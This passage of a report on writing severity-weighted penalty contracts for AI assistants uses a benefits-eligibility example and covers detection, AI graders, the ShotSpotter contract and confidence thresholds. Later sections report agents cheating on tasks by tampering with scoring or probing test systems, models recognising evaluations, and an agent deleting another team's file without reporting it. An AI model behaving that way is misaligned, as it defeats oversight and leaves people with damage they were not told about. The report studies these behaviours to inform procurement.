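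Numerical bands leave less to argue about, but they don't prevent all disputes. A score of 98.95% falls between the British template's target of 99% and its band for minor failures, which stops at 98.9%. TfL avoids this problem by specifying how many decimal places to calculate. The school-test contract doesn't make clear whether the supplier must miss 99% on both measures or only one.

For an AI assistant, the best test of a failure's class is probably a description of the answer itself, such as "told a person who met the published conditions that they did not qualify", along with examples that the parties have classified in advance.

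The parties also have to decide whether a repeated mistake is one failure or many. W3C's terminology includes an option to reduce the count when the same error recurs in a text, which is sensible if a translator misunderstood one term and used it 20 times. That option would be a mistake in the benefits contract, because if the assistant misreads one rule and turns away ten people, each of them loses money.

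Penalties can also depend on who was at fault. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Finance's *Land Registration Delivery Partner Contract* (2026) excuses the supplier if the buyer, another of the buyer's suppliers or an unrelated outside event caused the failure, but only if the supplier contributed nothing to it. The supplier gets points if something it specified even partly caused the failure. Under that rule, a benefits vendor that chose the underlying model would be penalized for errors caused by the developer's update. This is hard on the vendor and stricter than the compromise Morgan Lewis proposes, though the vendor did choose the developer.

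### Harms that depend on the person

The same mistake can be trivial for one person and disastrous for another. Similarly, in translation, a punctuation error can have a critical effect in a sensitive passage and no significant effect elsewhere, according to a scale from Transius, a research center at the University of Geneva.

The $1,000 weight for a wrongful refusal is best understood as an average. Suppose nine in ten wrongful refusals cost $500 because the person soon asks again and gets the right answer, and one in ten costs $5,500 because the person misses a deadline. The average is $1,000, but a vendor that pays $1,000 for every refusal has no extra reason to prevent the worst ones.

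The agency could instead charge for the harm each person actually suffered. This would be more accurate, but someone would have to follow up every case, look into people's finances and wait months for the outcome. The bill would also depend on things the vendor couldn't know when the assistant answered, such as whether the person had savings.

It is usually better to split the class using facts visible in the conversation. The agency could set a higher weight for refusals of emergency housing aid than for refusals of a small annual rebate, or for answers given within a week of a deadline. The vendor could then send the higher-weighted questions to a caseworker. The federal definitions similarly classify a failure by its likely consequences rather than its actual ones.

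Each time a class is split, the parties have another boundary to argue over and fewer failures in each class, which makes the counts noisier. Two or three classes of refusal would probably capture most of the difference in severity.

### Failures nobody listed

A list of failures covers only what its drafters thought of. The benefits contract, for example, has no class for wrongly telling someone that they *do* qualify. That person might turn down work or later have to repay the benefits, and the vendor would owe no penalty.

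The British template has a rating called "Other" for performance that its normal ratings can't describe, but this rating is for reports that the government must publish and carries no service points. The school-test contract defines "Defect" to include any software error that produces "unintelligible or incorrect results", whether or not a KPI covers it. A buyer with such a clause could argue that an unlisted wrong answer is a defect, but the contract would set no price for it, and the buyer might have to prove its loss.

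The agency could add a rule that puts any unlisted failure in the class with the most similar likely harm. The vendor will reasonably worry about surprise charges, so the rule might apply only after the agency has notified the vendor of the new failure type.

New types of failure could also start with a weight of zero. The Government Commercial Agency's *RM6331 Key performance indicators KPI and payment mechanism buyers guidance* lets British buyers give a KPI zero weight, so the supplier reports on it but owes no credit for missing it. After counting wrongful approvals for a few months, the agency and its vendor would know roughly how often these occur and could negotiate a weight.

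## Finding and counting the failures

A severity weight has no effect if nobody finds the failure. The detection probability is the chance that the parties find a given failure and count it under the contract. It tends to be lowest for the most harmful failures.

Severe failures are usually rare, since a product that often made them would be hard to sell, and the person affected may not notice them. Someone the benefits assistant wrongly turns away will often believe the answer, and a reviewer who reads the conversation can spot the mistake only if they know the eligibility rules. Needless handoffs are much easier to count, because the system logs every handoff and the caseworker who takes over can see whether the assistant should have answered.

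### What a random sample can show

Suppose the agency checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no wrongful refusals. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding no wrongful refusals in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule of three therefore gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n checks without a failure.

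To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would therefore need about 30,000 checked answers without a single wrongful refusal. At five minutes each, the checks would take 2,500 hours. Even a vendor with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have only about a 22% chance of passing this test.

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 queries a month and wrongly refuses someone in ten of them. If the agency checks a random 1,000 answers each month, each wrongful refusal has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so about 90% of the agency's monthly reports will show no wrongful refusals.

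The vendor's incentives depend on how often failures are detected as well as on the size of the penalty. If the agency detects 1% of wrongful refusals, a $1,000 penalty for each one detected costs the vendor an average of $10 per refusal. A needless handoff costs the vendor $5 if the system logs them all. The harm from a wrongful refusal is 200 times as large, but the expected penalty is only twice as large. The agency could compensate by raising the penalty, within legal limits, or by detecting more of the failures.

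### Checking the riskiest answers

The agency can find many more failures with the same number of checks if it looks where they are likely to be. Suppose 5,000 of the month's 100,000 answers tell someone that they don't qualify. All ten wrongful refusals are among those 5,000. If the agency spends its 1,000 checks there, the detection probability rises from 1% to 20%, and it will find at least one wrongful refusal in 89% of months. It also needs fewer checks to verify the target, because 1 in 10,000 queries is the same as 1 in 500 refusals. By the rule of three, 1,500 checks that find no wrongful refusals would be enough.

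When the agency estimates the total, it has to count each failure it finds as five to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also reserve some checks for the other 95,000 answers, because the software that picks out refusals may miss vague ones.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines two versions of this idea for models already in use. The reviewer divides outputs into groups and, within each group, samples more heavily from those the model probably got wrong. The best possible sample would concentrate on the actual errors, but the reviewer can't identify those without checking and has to rely on estimates of risk. The grouping gives some protection when those estimates are poor.

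A similar method can help estimate failure rates before launch. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have a model write many answers, and they periodically shift effort toward the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in a rare failure. In their experiments on safety tasks, this estimated failure rates more efficiently and reliably than plain random sampling. But it relies on signals from inside the model, so an agency that only has access to the vendor's product couldn't use it without the vendor's help.

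### Who does the counting

| Method | Most useful for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own reports | Events that the system logs automatically, such as handoffs | Failures that are expensive for the vendor to report |
| User complaints | Mistakes that people notice, such as wrong opening hours | Wrongful refusals that people believe |
| Human audit | Difficult answers that need judgment | Rare failures, unless reviewers concentrate on risky answers |
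| AI graders | Screening every answer | Mistakes that the grader's own model would also make |
| Independent tests | Difficult rules with known answers | Failures that arise only in real use |

Vendor reports and complaints cost the agency little, but neither is a good basis for counting wrongful refusals. The vendor would lose $1,000 for each refusal it reported, and people who don't know they qualify won't know to complain.

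Human reviewers can be reliable if they have the right material. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, two authors rated answers independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They didn't need special legal expertise because each question came with an official answer and the relevant legal documents. The agency could give its reviewers the rules, but real queries don't come with an official answer.

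### AI graders

An AI grader is a language model that checks another system's answers. It could read all 100,000 of the assistant's answers each month, which no team of human reviewers could do cheaply. Graders' error rates depend heavily on the task.

In *Beyond Case Law*, the grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, so it was too strict. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policies, found the opposite bias. Its grader, GPT-5.4, gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave them 1.24. Agreement on the correctness of individual answers was slight, with a kappa of 0.144. Agreement was higher, at 0.400, on whether the documents the assistant had retrieved supported an answer. The weak agreement on correctness is worrying for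 the benefits agency, because a wrongful refusal can cite a real rule and apply it incorrectly.

Graders also catch more errors when combined with other methods. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested this on records of AI agents doing clinical tasks, with errors planted in the records. A majority vote of AI graders caught 87% of the errors, a checker that applied fixed rules caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% overall but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. In the benefits example, a simple rule could flag any refusal the assistant gave without first asking for the person's income.

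Adding more AI graders may help less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automated grader made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Three language models repeated those errors in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. A grader might likewise misread the same eligibility rule as the assistant it is checking.

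Even a fairly accurate grader isn't enough to decide penalties when failures are this rare. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* rejected about 15% of the answers that people considered correct and caught about 97% of the incorrect ones. At those rates, it would flag roughly 15,000 good answers a month to find the ten wrongful refusals. If it graded only the 5,000 refusals, it would flag about 760 answers, including nearly all of the ten. Human reviewers could check all of those in fewer than 1,000 checks, and the detection probability would rise from 20% to about 97%.

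That is probably too optimistic for real benefits queries, and a grader as lenient as the one in *Unjamming Deferrals* would miss more failures. The agency can measure how many its grader misses by having people check a random sample of the refusals that the grader passed.

### Tests and real use

An independent tester can ask the assistant prepared questions and compare its replies with known answers. The agency could focus such a test on the most difficult rules if the contract gave it that right. The results are useful only if the assistant behaves the same way with the public as it does in the test.

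Many models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 language models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

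The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. Hua and colleagues showed that this can happen by training a model to do it, but Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they mention that they are in a test. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

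*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measure.

A more ordinary problem, that test questions are often clearer than real ones, may matter more for a benefits assistant. People who need help leave out facts or misunderstand what the assistant asks. The agency could reduce both problems by building test questions from past queries, with personal details removed, and sending them through the same channel the public uses.

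### When the model changes

An acceptance test, which a system must pass before the customer accepts it, covers only the version tested. If the developer replaces the underlying model six months later, the assistant may handle some rules better and others worse. The agency can't add checks of the new version to its earlier total, so under the rule of three it has to start counting again from zero.

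The agency might never finish a random sample. At 1,000 checks a month, 30,000 checks would take two and a half years. If the developer updates the model every six months, the agency will have checked only 6,000 answers from each version, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 2,000 at best. The 1,500 targeted checks would take six weeks.

A quicker way to find new problems is to run a fixed set of past eligibility questions through the old and new versions. Reviewers then read only the cases where the versions disagree about whether someone qualifies. This misses errors that both versions make, but the agency had a chance to find those in its earlier tests. The contract would have to require the vendor to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running until the comparison is done.

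*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes a way to write changes of this kind into a service-level agreement. It extends ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, with qualities that matter for AI agents, such as how often an agent needs a person's input and whether its answers are consistent. It also defines a machine-readable language for the agreement, in which each target consists of a metric, a threshold and a comparison between them. In the paper's example, the average time before an agent starts to reply must be under one second across the last ten messages.

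To account for AI's unpredictability, each metric can include an uncertainty value, and a "drift" metric subtracts one period's average from the next period's. An agency could use drift to detect a change after an update without knowing what the developer had altered.

AgentSLA's software checks whether an agreement is written correctly, but it doesn't test whether the measurements are right or whether vendors improve in response. The language also has no element for severity weights or penalties. A drift metric is only as accurate as the failure count it uses. If an update doubled wrongful refusals from 10 to 20 a month, random samples of 1,000 answers before and after would both contain none about 74% of the time, and the metric would then show no change.

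### The ShotSpotter contract

New York City has several years of experience with a contract that penalizes one kind of detection failure but not another. The contract is for ShotSpotter, which uses more than 2,000 sound sensors to detect gunfire. Software classifies each sound, and employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, confirm or change the classification. If they conclude that the sound was a gunshot, the New York City Police Department (NYPD) receives an alert. The system can fail by missing a shooting or by sending officers to investigate a firework.

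The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, describes the standard that NYPD added when it renewed the contract in 2021. SoundThinking must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered areas and locate it within 25 meters, with exceptions for silencers and small-caliber rounds. If it falls short in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The score is:

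alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

SoundThinking scored 84% in Manhattan in July 2022, with 95 alerts, 7 missed shootings and 11 wrongly dismissed ones. False alerts raise the score because the formula counts every alert as a success. Adding 67 false alerts that month would have raised the score to exactly 90%. The audit doesn't show that SoundThinking padded its alerts, but the New York City Comptroller said that the standard gave the company a "strong incentive to over-report".

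The two ways of measuring performance gave very different results. In June 2023, the police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), found 47 to be unfounded (5%) and could not confirm the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours on the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts. By the contract's formula, ShotSpotter scored between 90% and 97% in every borough that month. Across all the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

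SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit was "gravely flawed" and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun. For example, people who shoot from a car may leave no shell casings behind, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The NYPD made similar points. This is a fair objection to treating every unconfirmed alert as false. In June 2023, the true share of false alerts could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%.

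But SoundThinking's reply also casts doubt on its own score. The company says that 75–80% of gunfire in New York is never reported to 911. Under the contract, a missed shooting counts only if the police learn of it another way, such as from a 911 call or a patrol. If they learned of only a quarter of the gunfire that ShotSpotter failed to report, the 18 known failures in Manhattan in July 2022 would imply a total of 72, and the score would fall from 84% to 57%. The audit gives some support to the company's general point, since 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023 had no matching 911 call.

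SoundThinking reports paying only $90,756 in penalties through June 2024, roughly half a percent of its fees since the standard took effect. The most it could owe was about $1.13 million a year. In May 2024 its Manhattan score was 83%, but it owed nothing because it passed in the other two months of the quarter. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so the penalty for failing to report a shot into the air is the same as for failing to report one that hits someone.

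The auditors recommended a standard that accounted for unconfirmed alerts and advised NYPD not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. NYPD rejected the advice on renewal, arguing that losing the system could endanger the public. The Record's *Police records show ShotSpotter is wildly inaccurate in New York City* reports that Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defender organization, later examined about 62,000 alerts from a nine-year period and found that police had confirmed gunfire in 16% of them. According to Brooklyn Defenders, the police had tracked these outcomes since 2015 without publishing them. SoundThinking disputed the Brooklyn Defenders' report too. Chittum, in *ShotSpotter Fires Back*, cited a 2021 murder case in which an alert had brought officers to the scene.

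In February 2025 the comptroller, Brad Lander, declined to register a renewal of the contract on procedural grounds, including an extra one-year option that city rules didn't allow. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) says the audit played no part in the decision, but Lander repeated the complaint that the contract had no penalty for false alerts. SoundThinking answered that its contracts contain strict performance standards with financial penalties, which is true but doesn't address false alerts.

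Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million. The announcement repeats the 90% obligation, gives an average "accuracy rate" of 94% for 2024, and doesn't mention false alerts. The system still appeared to be in use in February 2026, when the NYPD updated its *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026).

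## How a vendor responds to unequal penalties

When some failures cost a vendor more than others, its cheapest response is usually to make the AI system more cautious about the expensive ones. For the benefits assistant, caution mostly means handing the question to a caseworker, so what the vendor pays for a handoff matters as much as what it pays for an error.

### When to answer and when to hand off

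Suppose a handoff costs the vendor c and a wrong answer costs it w. If the assistant's answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer costs the vendor (1 − p)w on average. This is less than the cost of a handoff when

p > 1 − c/w

The assistant should therefore answer only when its confidence is above this threshold. In the example, c is $5 and a minor error costs $20, so the threshold for minor matters is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. A wrongful refusal costs $1,000, so the assistant should be 99.5% sure before it tells someone that they don't qualify. These figures assume that the agency detects every failure and that the vendor hasn't reached the cap on penalties.

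Other prices give very different thresholds:

| Minor error | Wrongful refusal | Handoff | Threshold for minor matters | Threshold for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1,000 | $5 | 75% | 99.5% |
| $20 | $20 | $5 | 75% | 75% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $5 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| $20 | $1,000 | $20 | 0% | 98% |
| $20 | $1,000 | Nothing | 100% | 100% |

The second row shows a flat penalty of $20 for any error. If the assistant is 90% sure that someone doesn't qualify, it tells them so, because the vendor expects to pay $2 for the answer and $5 for a handoff. Yet the expected harm from that answer is $100. A flat penalty of $1,000 would make the assistant too cautious. If it were 90% sure of an office's opening hours, it would hand the question off, doing $5 of harm to avoid an expected $2 of harm.

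The charge for a handoff can also be too high or too low. At $20, the assistant would answer every question about opening hours, even if the answer was a guess. If handoffs were free, it would hand off every question whose answer was at all uncertain, which is nearly all of them. The vendor would still collect its $50,000 a month, while the agency's staff would handle up to 100,000 extra queries at a cost of up to $500,000.

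The contract might charge the vendor only for handoffs where the assistant could have answered correctly. A handoff then costs the vendor pc on average, and the threshold becomes w/(w + c). This raises the threshold to 80% for minor matters and leaves it at about 99.5% for refusals.

### The same rule in machine learning

Researchers developed this kind of rule long before language models. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a table of what each prediction costs in each possible case and chooses the prediction with the lowest expected cost. With two possible predictions and no charge for correct ones, that gives the w/(w + c) threshold. For the types of classifier common at the time, Elkan recommended training as usual and applying the costs afterwards, when using the probability estimates to make decisions. A vendor could do the same without changing the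 underlying model.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper worked this way. The paper proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t and a scoring rule: one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have used similar penalties.

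The benefits contract applies this kind of test in dollars. Compared with a $5 handoff, a correct refusal saves the vendor $5, while a wrongful one costs it $995 more, or 199 times as much. The scoring rule gives the same 199-to-1 penalty for a threshold of 99.5%. For minor matters, the ratio is three to one.

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical for a benchmark because harm is "specific to the problem, the target application, and the user group". Their scheme also treats all wrong answers to a question as equally bad. A purchaser can avoid both limitations by setting a separate penalty for each severity class in its own application.

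### Telling the model about the penalties

A vendor's easiest option is to add a line to the system prompt explaining what each kind of error costs. The evidence suggests that models respond to such lines erratically, so a vendor can't assume that a model will apply a threshold just because the prompt states it.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave trivia questions to 12 versions of four small open models, along with a scoring rule like the one above. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without that instruction, the models answered more questions at the higher threshold. Permitting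 the models to say "I don't know", with no threshold, had more effect than three rewordings of the scoring rule.

If the vendor's model behaved like this, mentioning handoffs in the prompt would make the assistant hand off many questions, including ones it should answer itself. It would hand off a question about opening hours almost as readily as one about eligibility.

Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of their argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, the four frontier models in the case study abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still too willing to guess, and at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

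The right wording also varies from model to model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and could ask an "oracle" model for help when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which is much like a handoff. A prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which asked for help less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of 20 other prompts, Gemma asked for help more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. GPT-4o asked for help too often, on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Both models are old now, but a vendor that switched models would still be wise to retest its prompts.

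### Applying the threshold outside the model

The vendor can instead estimate the chance that each answer is right and let ordinary software decide whether to send it. This is standard practice for simpler systems. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a classifier's default cutoff of 50% is probably wrong when some errors cost more than others. It uses credit decisions as its example.

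Language models don't provide a reliable probability that each answer is correct, so the vendor has to construct one. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and used a set of graded answers to convert the response into a probability. Software then withheld any answer below the threshold. The table compares this with the "I abstain" line.

| Threshold | Questions answered with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy | Questions answered with the outside threshold | Accuracy |
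|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the outside threshold, the models answered fewer questions as the penalty for errors rose, as they should. At the 50% threshold, they answered over six times as many questions as with the "I abstain" line alone, and their 71% accuracy made that worthwhile under the scoring rule. But at the 90% threshold, the system declined 96% of the questions. These were small models that got only 35–61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them. A frontier model given the benefits rules should do much better, although its threshold for refusing someone would be 99.5%.

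The method also depends on having graded answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and applied them to a set about different subjects, the system did worse at the 75% threshold than if it had never answered. A benefits vendor would therefore need graded answers to the agency's own queries. By the rule of three, the vendor would need about 600 refusals without an error to show that a group of refusals is at least 99.5% reliable.

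A better method of checking answers can reduce both errors and handoffs. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left a 14-billion-parameter model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Compared with a calibrated filter based on the model's own judgment, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut errors among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, not used in training, the selector beat the filter but did worse than never answering. This again suggests that a vendor can't rely on a selector trained on one client's queries to work on another's.

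### Filters and human review

The vendor could also hold back every refusal until a caseworker has checked it. The assistant gives about 5,000 refusals a month, so if each check costs the vendor $5, checking them all would cost $25,000, half the fee. The penalties for the ten wrongful refusals would have been $10,000, so paying them would be cheaper than checking every refusal.

Under the threshold rule, a $5 check is worth paying for only if a refusal has more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The average refusal has a 0.2% chance, so the vendor needs a way to pick out the doubtful ones. An AI grader as accurate as the one in the earlier example would flag about 760 of the 5,000 refusals, including nearly all of the wrongful ones. Checking those 760 would cost $3,800 and save the vendor about $9,700, ignoring the cap and the small cost of running the grader.

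With a flat $20 penalty, the same ten refusals would cost the vendor only $200, and it would have no financial reason to check even the 760. The severity weight makes the review worthwhile. But the agency shouldn't expect a high penalty alone to ensure that a human confirms every refusal. If the agency wants every refusal confirmed for reasons other than cost, such as fairness to applicants, it should require this in the contract.

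### Choosing a different model

Changing the model takes more work, because the vendor has to retest its prompts, filters and confidence estimates, and the new model may cost more to run. But the change can make a very large difference. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The table gives some of the rates, including several from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

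| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A vendor could greatly reduce cheating by switching to another model from the same developer, since Gemini 4 Neon's rate is about an eighth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Smaller differences are less informative. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate might be close to either GPT-6.2 Astra's or Gemini 4 Neon's.

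Cheating on agent tasks is a different failure from misreading a benefits rule, and a model that avoids one may still be prone to the other. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A vendor would need to compare candidate models on the failures its contract penalizes. But the cheating rates matter for any contract that bases payment on a count, because an agent that tends to game its instructions could lower the count in ways the vendor did not intend.

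If the vendor can't change models, stricter instructions may help. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Adding a list of forbidden behaviors and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. The UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, so the problem isn't specific to one company's tests.

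### Fine-tuning

A vendor with enough data could train the model directly on the contract's penalties, but results so far are mixed. Besides their selector, Terven and colleagues tested four ways of retraining the model, using a reward that decreased for wrong answers and was zero for abstaining. Across 12 training runs, none of the changes they compared produced a consistent gain.

Moon trained a small open model on examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But both versions answered too readily when the prompt began "Keep your reply to a few words." At the 75% threshold, that line raised the two-threshold version's answer rate from 1% to more than 93%. A benefits vendor could easily add such a line to make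 answers fit in a text message, and would first learn of the problem from the penalties.

These experiments may underestimate how well fine-tuning works for a contract, because they mostly tested one model across many thresholds, while a contract fixes its penalty weights in advance. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single penalty did better than a threshold applied outside the model when the penalty was high. The same review describes a risk found by Che and colleagues, that training a model with reinforcement learning that penalizes errors can make it always abstain, which is similar to the risk in a contract that doesn't penalize handoffs.

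For most vendors, Elkan's advice to leave training alone and apply the error costs afterwards still looks sensible. Thresholds and selectors are cheaper than retraining, and the vendor can adjust them when the agency changes a penalty weight.

### Effort moves to what is priced

Besides the failures that the contract penalizes, the vendor's staff could work on problems that it doesn't mention. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this situation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure performance on some tasks better than on others. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. In their best-known example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking because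 the tests don't measure them.

The benefits contract penalizes wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. Suppose each wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm, each wrongful approval does $800, and an hour of an engineer's time would prevent either one wrongful refusal or three wrongful approvals. The agency would rather have the engineer work on approvals, because that prevents $2,400 of harm instead of $1,000, but the vendor saves money only by working on refusals.

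The vendor might even make approvals worse. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that someone doesn't qualify. Telling them so has an expected penalty of $400, and handing the question off costs $5. Telling them they qualify is probably wrong but costs the vendor nothing. A vendor that cared only about penalties would set the assistant to approve everyone it was unsure about.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task is hard to measure, weaker incentives for the other tasks can be better, and sometimes a fixed payment is best. This relies on their assumption that people do some useful work without a bonus, which is reasonable for a vendor that wants its contract renewed. They also suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't and giving them to different people. The agency could keep eligibility decisions for its own staff and have the vendor handle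 opening hours, forms and appointments, where mistakes are fairly easy to count.

The argument is weaker when the same work improves several things at once. Giving the assistant better access to the current rules, or using a more accurate model, would probably reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, even though only wrongful refusals carry a penalty. Thresholds and filters mostly turn one kind of outcome into another, but they are the cheapest options, so a vendor will probably try them first. This is another reason for the agency to count wrongful approvals even while they carry no penalty.

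### What the contract leaves out

No list of penalties can cover every failure. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons: designers can't foresee every situation, and some of what they care about is hard to write down.

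Contracts between people work despite their gaps because things like courts, professional customs and common sense help fill them. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if vases aren't in the contract, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill such gaps the way people do, by drawing on the surrounding rules and norms.

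Current language models know a lot about those norms, but they don't always act on them. Faisal describes a case from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Whoever wrote the instructions probably thought they were complete enough.

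In a severity-weighted contract for AI, such gaps can appear between the agency and the vendor, and between the vendor and the assistant. If the vendor exploits a gap in the contract, the agency can complain, decline to renew or go to court, and the vendor's employees understand what the assistant is for. But if the vendor trained or selected the assistant purely to keep penalties low, the assistant could end up approving doubtful applicants because that scored well, even if nobody at the vendor decided it should. The agency can reduce this risk by asking how the vendor uses the penalties in training and testing, and by having the contract state in words that its purpose is for eligible people to learn they qualify and for others to get a correct explanation.

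### Whether one purchaser can influence training

The remaining option is to ask the model developer to train the model differently. Asking is easy, but the developer would have little reason to change a model that it sells to many other customers. The benefits contract is worth $600,000 a year to the vendor, and its penalties can't exceed $90,000. Only part of the fee reaches the developer, which usually pays none of the penalties.

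Those customers would also want different confidence thresholds. The agency needs 99.5% confidence before a refusal, while a shop that recommends shoes might be happy with 60%. Training the model to be as cautious as the agency wants would make it much less useful to the shop. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a single model could be the best available at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. The developer would only have to teach the model to judge its own confidence and follow the stated threshold, which each purchaser could then set for itself. This is a much more reasonable request than one for a special benefits-advice model, and meeting it would help almost everyone who uses the model for serious work. Moon's results suggest that small open models are far from being able to do this.

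Purchasers could put some pressure on developers if vendors with large penalties switched to models that made fewer severe errors. The developers they left would lose sales and might try to find out why. Developers are unlikely to notice one agency's vendor switching, but they might notice if many agencies used the same test and published the results. Developers already compete on public benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues argue that changing how those benchmarks score wrong answers would do more than adding another specialized test of hallucination. An agency that wanted to affect training might therefore achieve more by contributing difficult eligibility questions to a widely used benchmark, with a stated penalty for errors, than by raising the weights in its own contract.

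## How large a penalty must be and what the law allows

To give the vendor enough reason to prevent a failure, the expected penalty should equal the harm. If a failure does harm h and the agency detects it with probability d, the penalty must be h/d.

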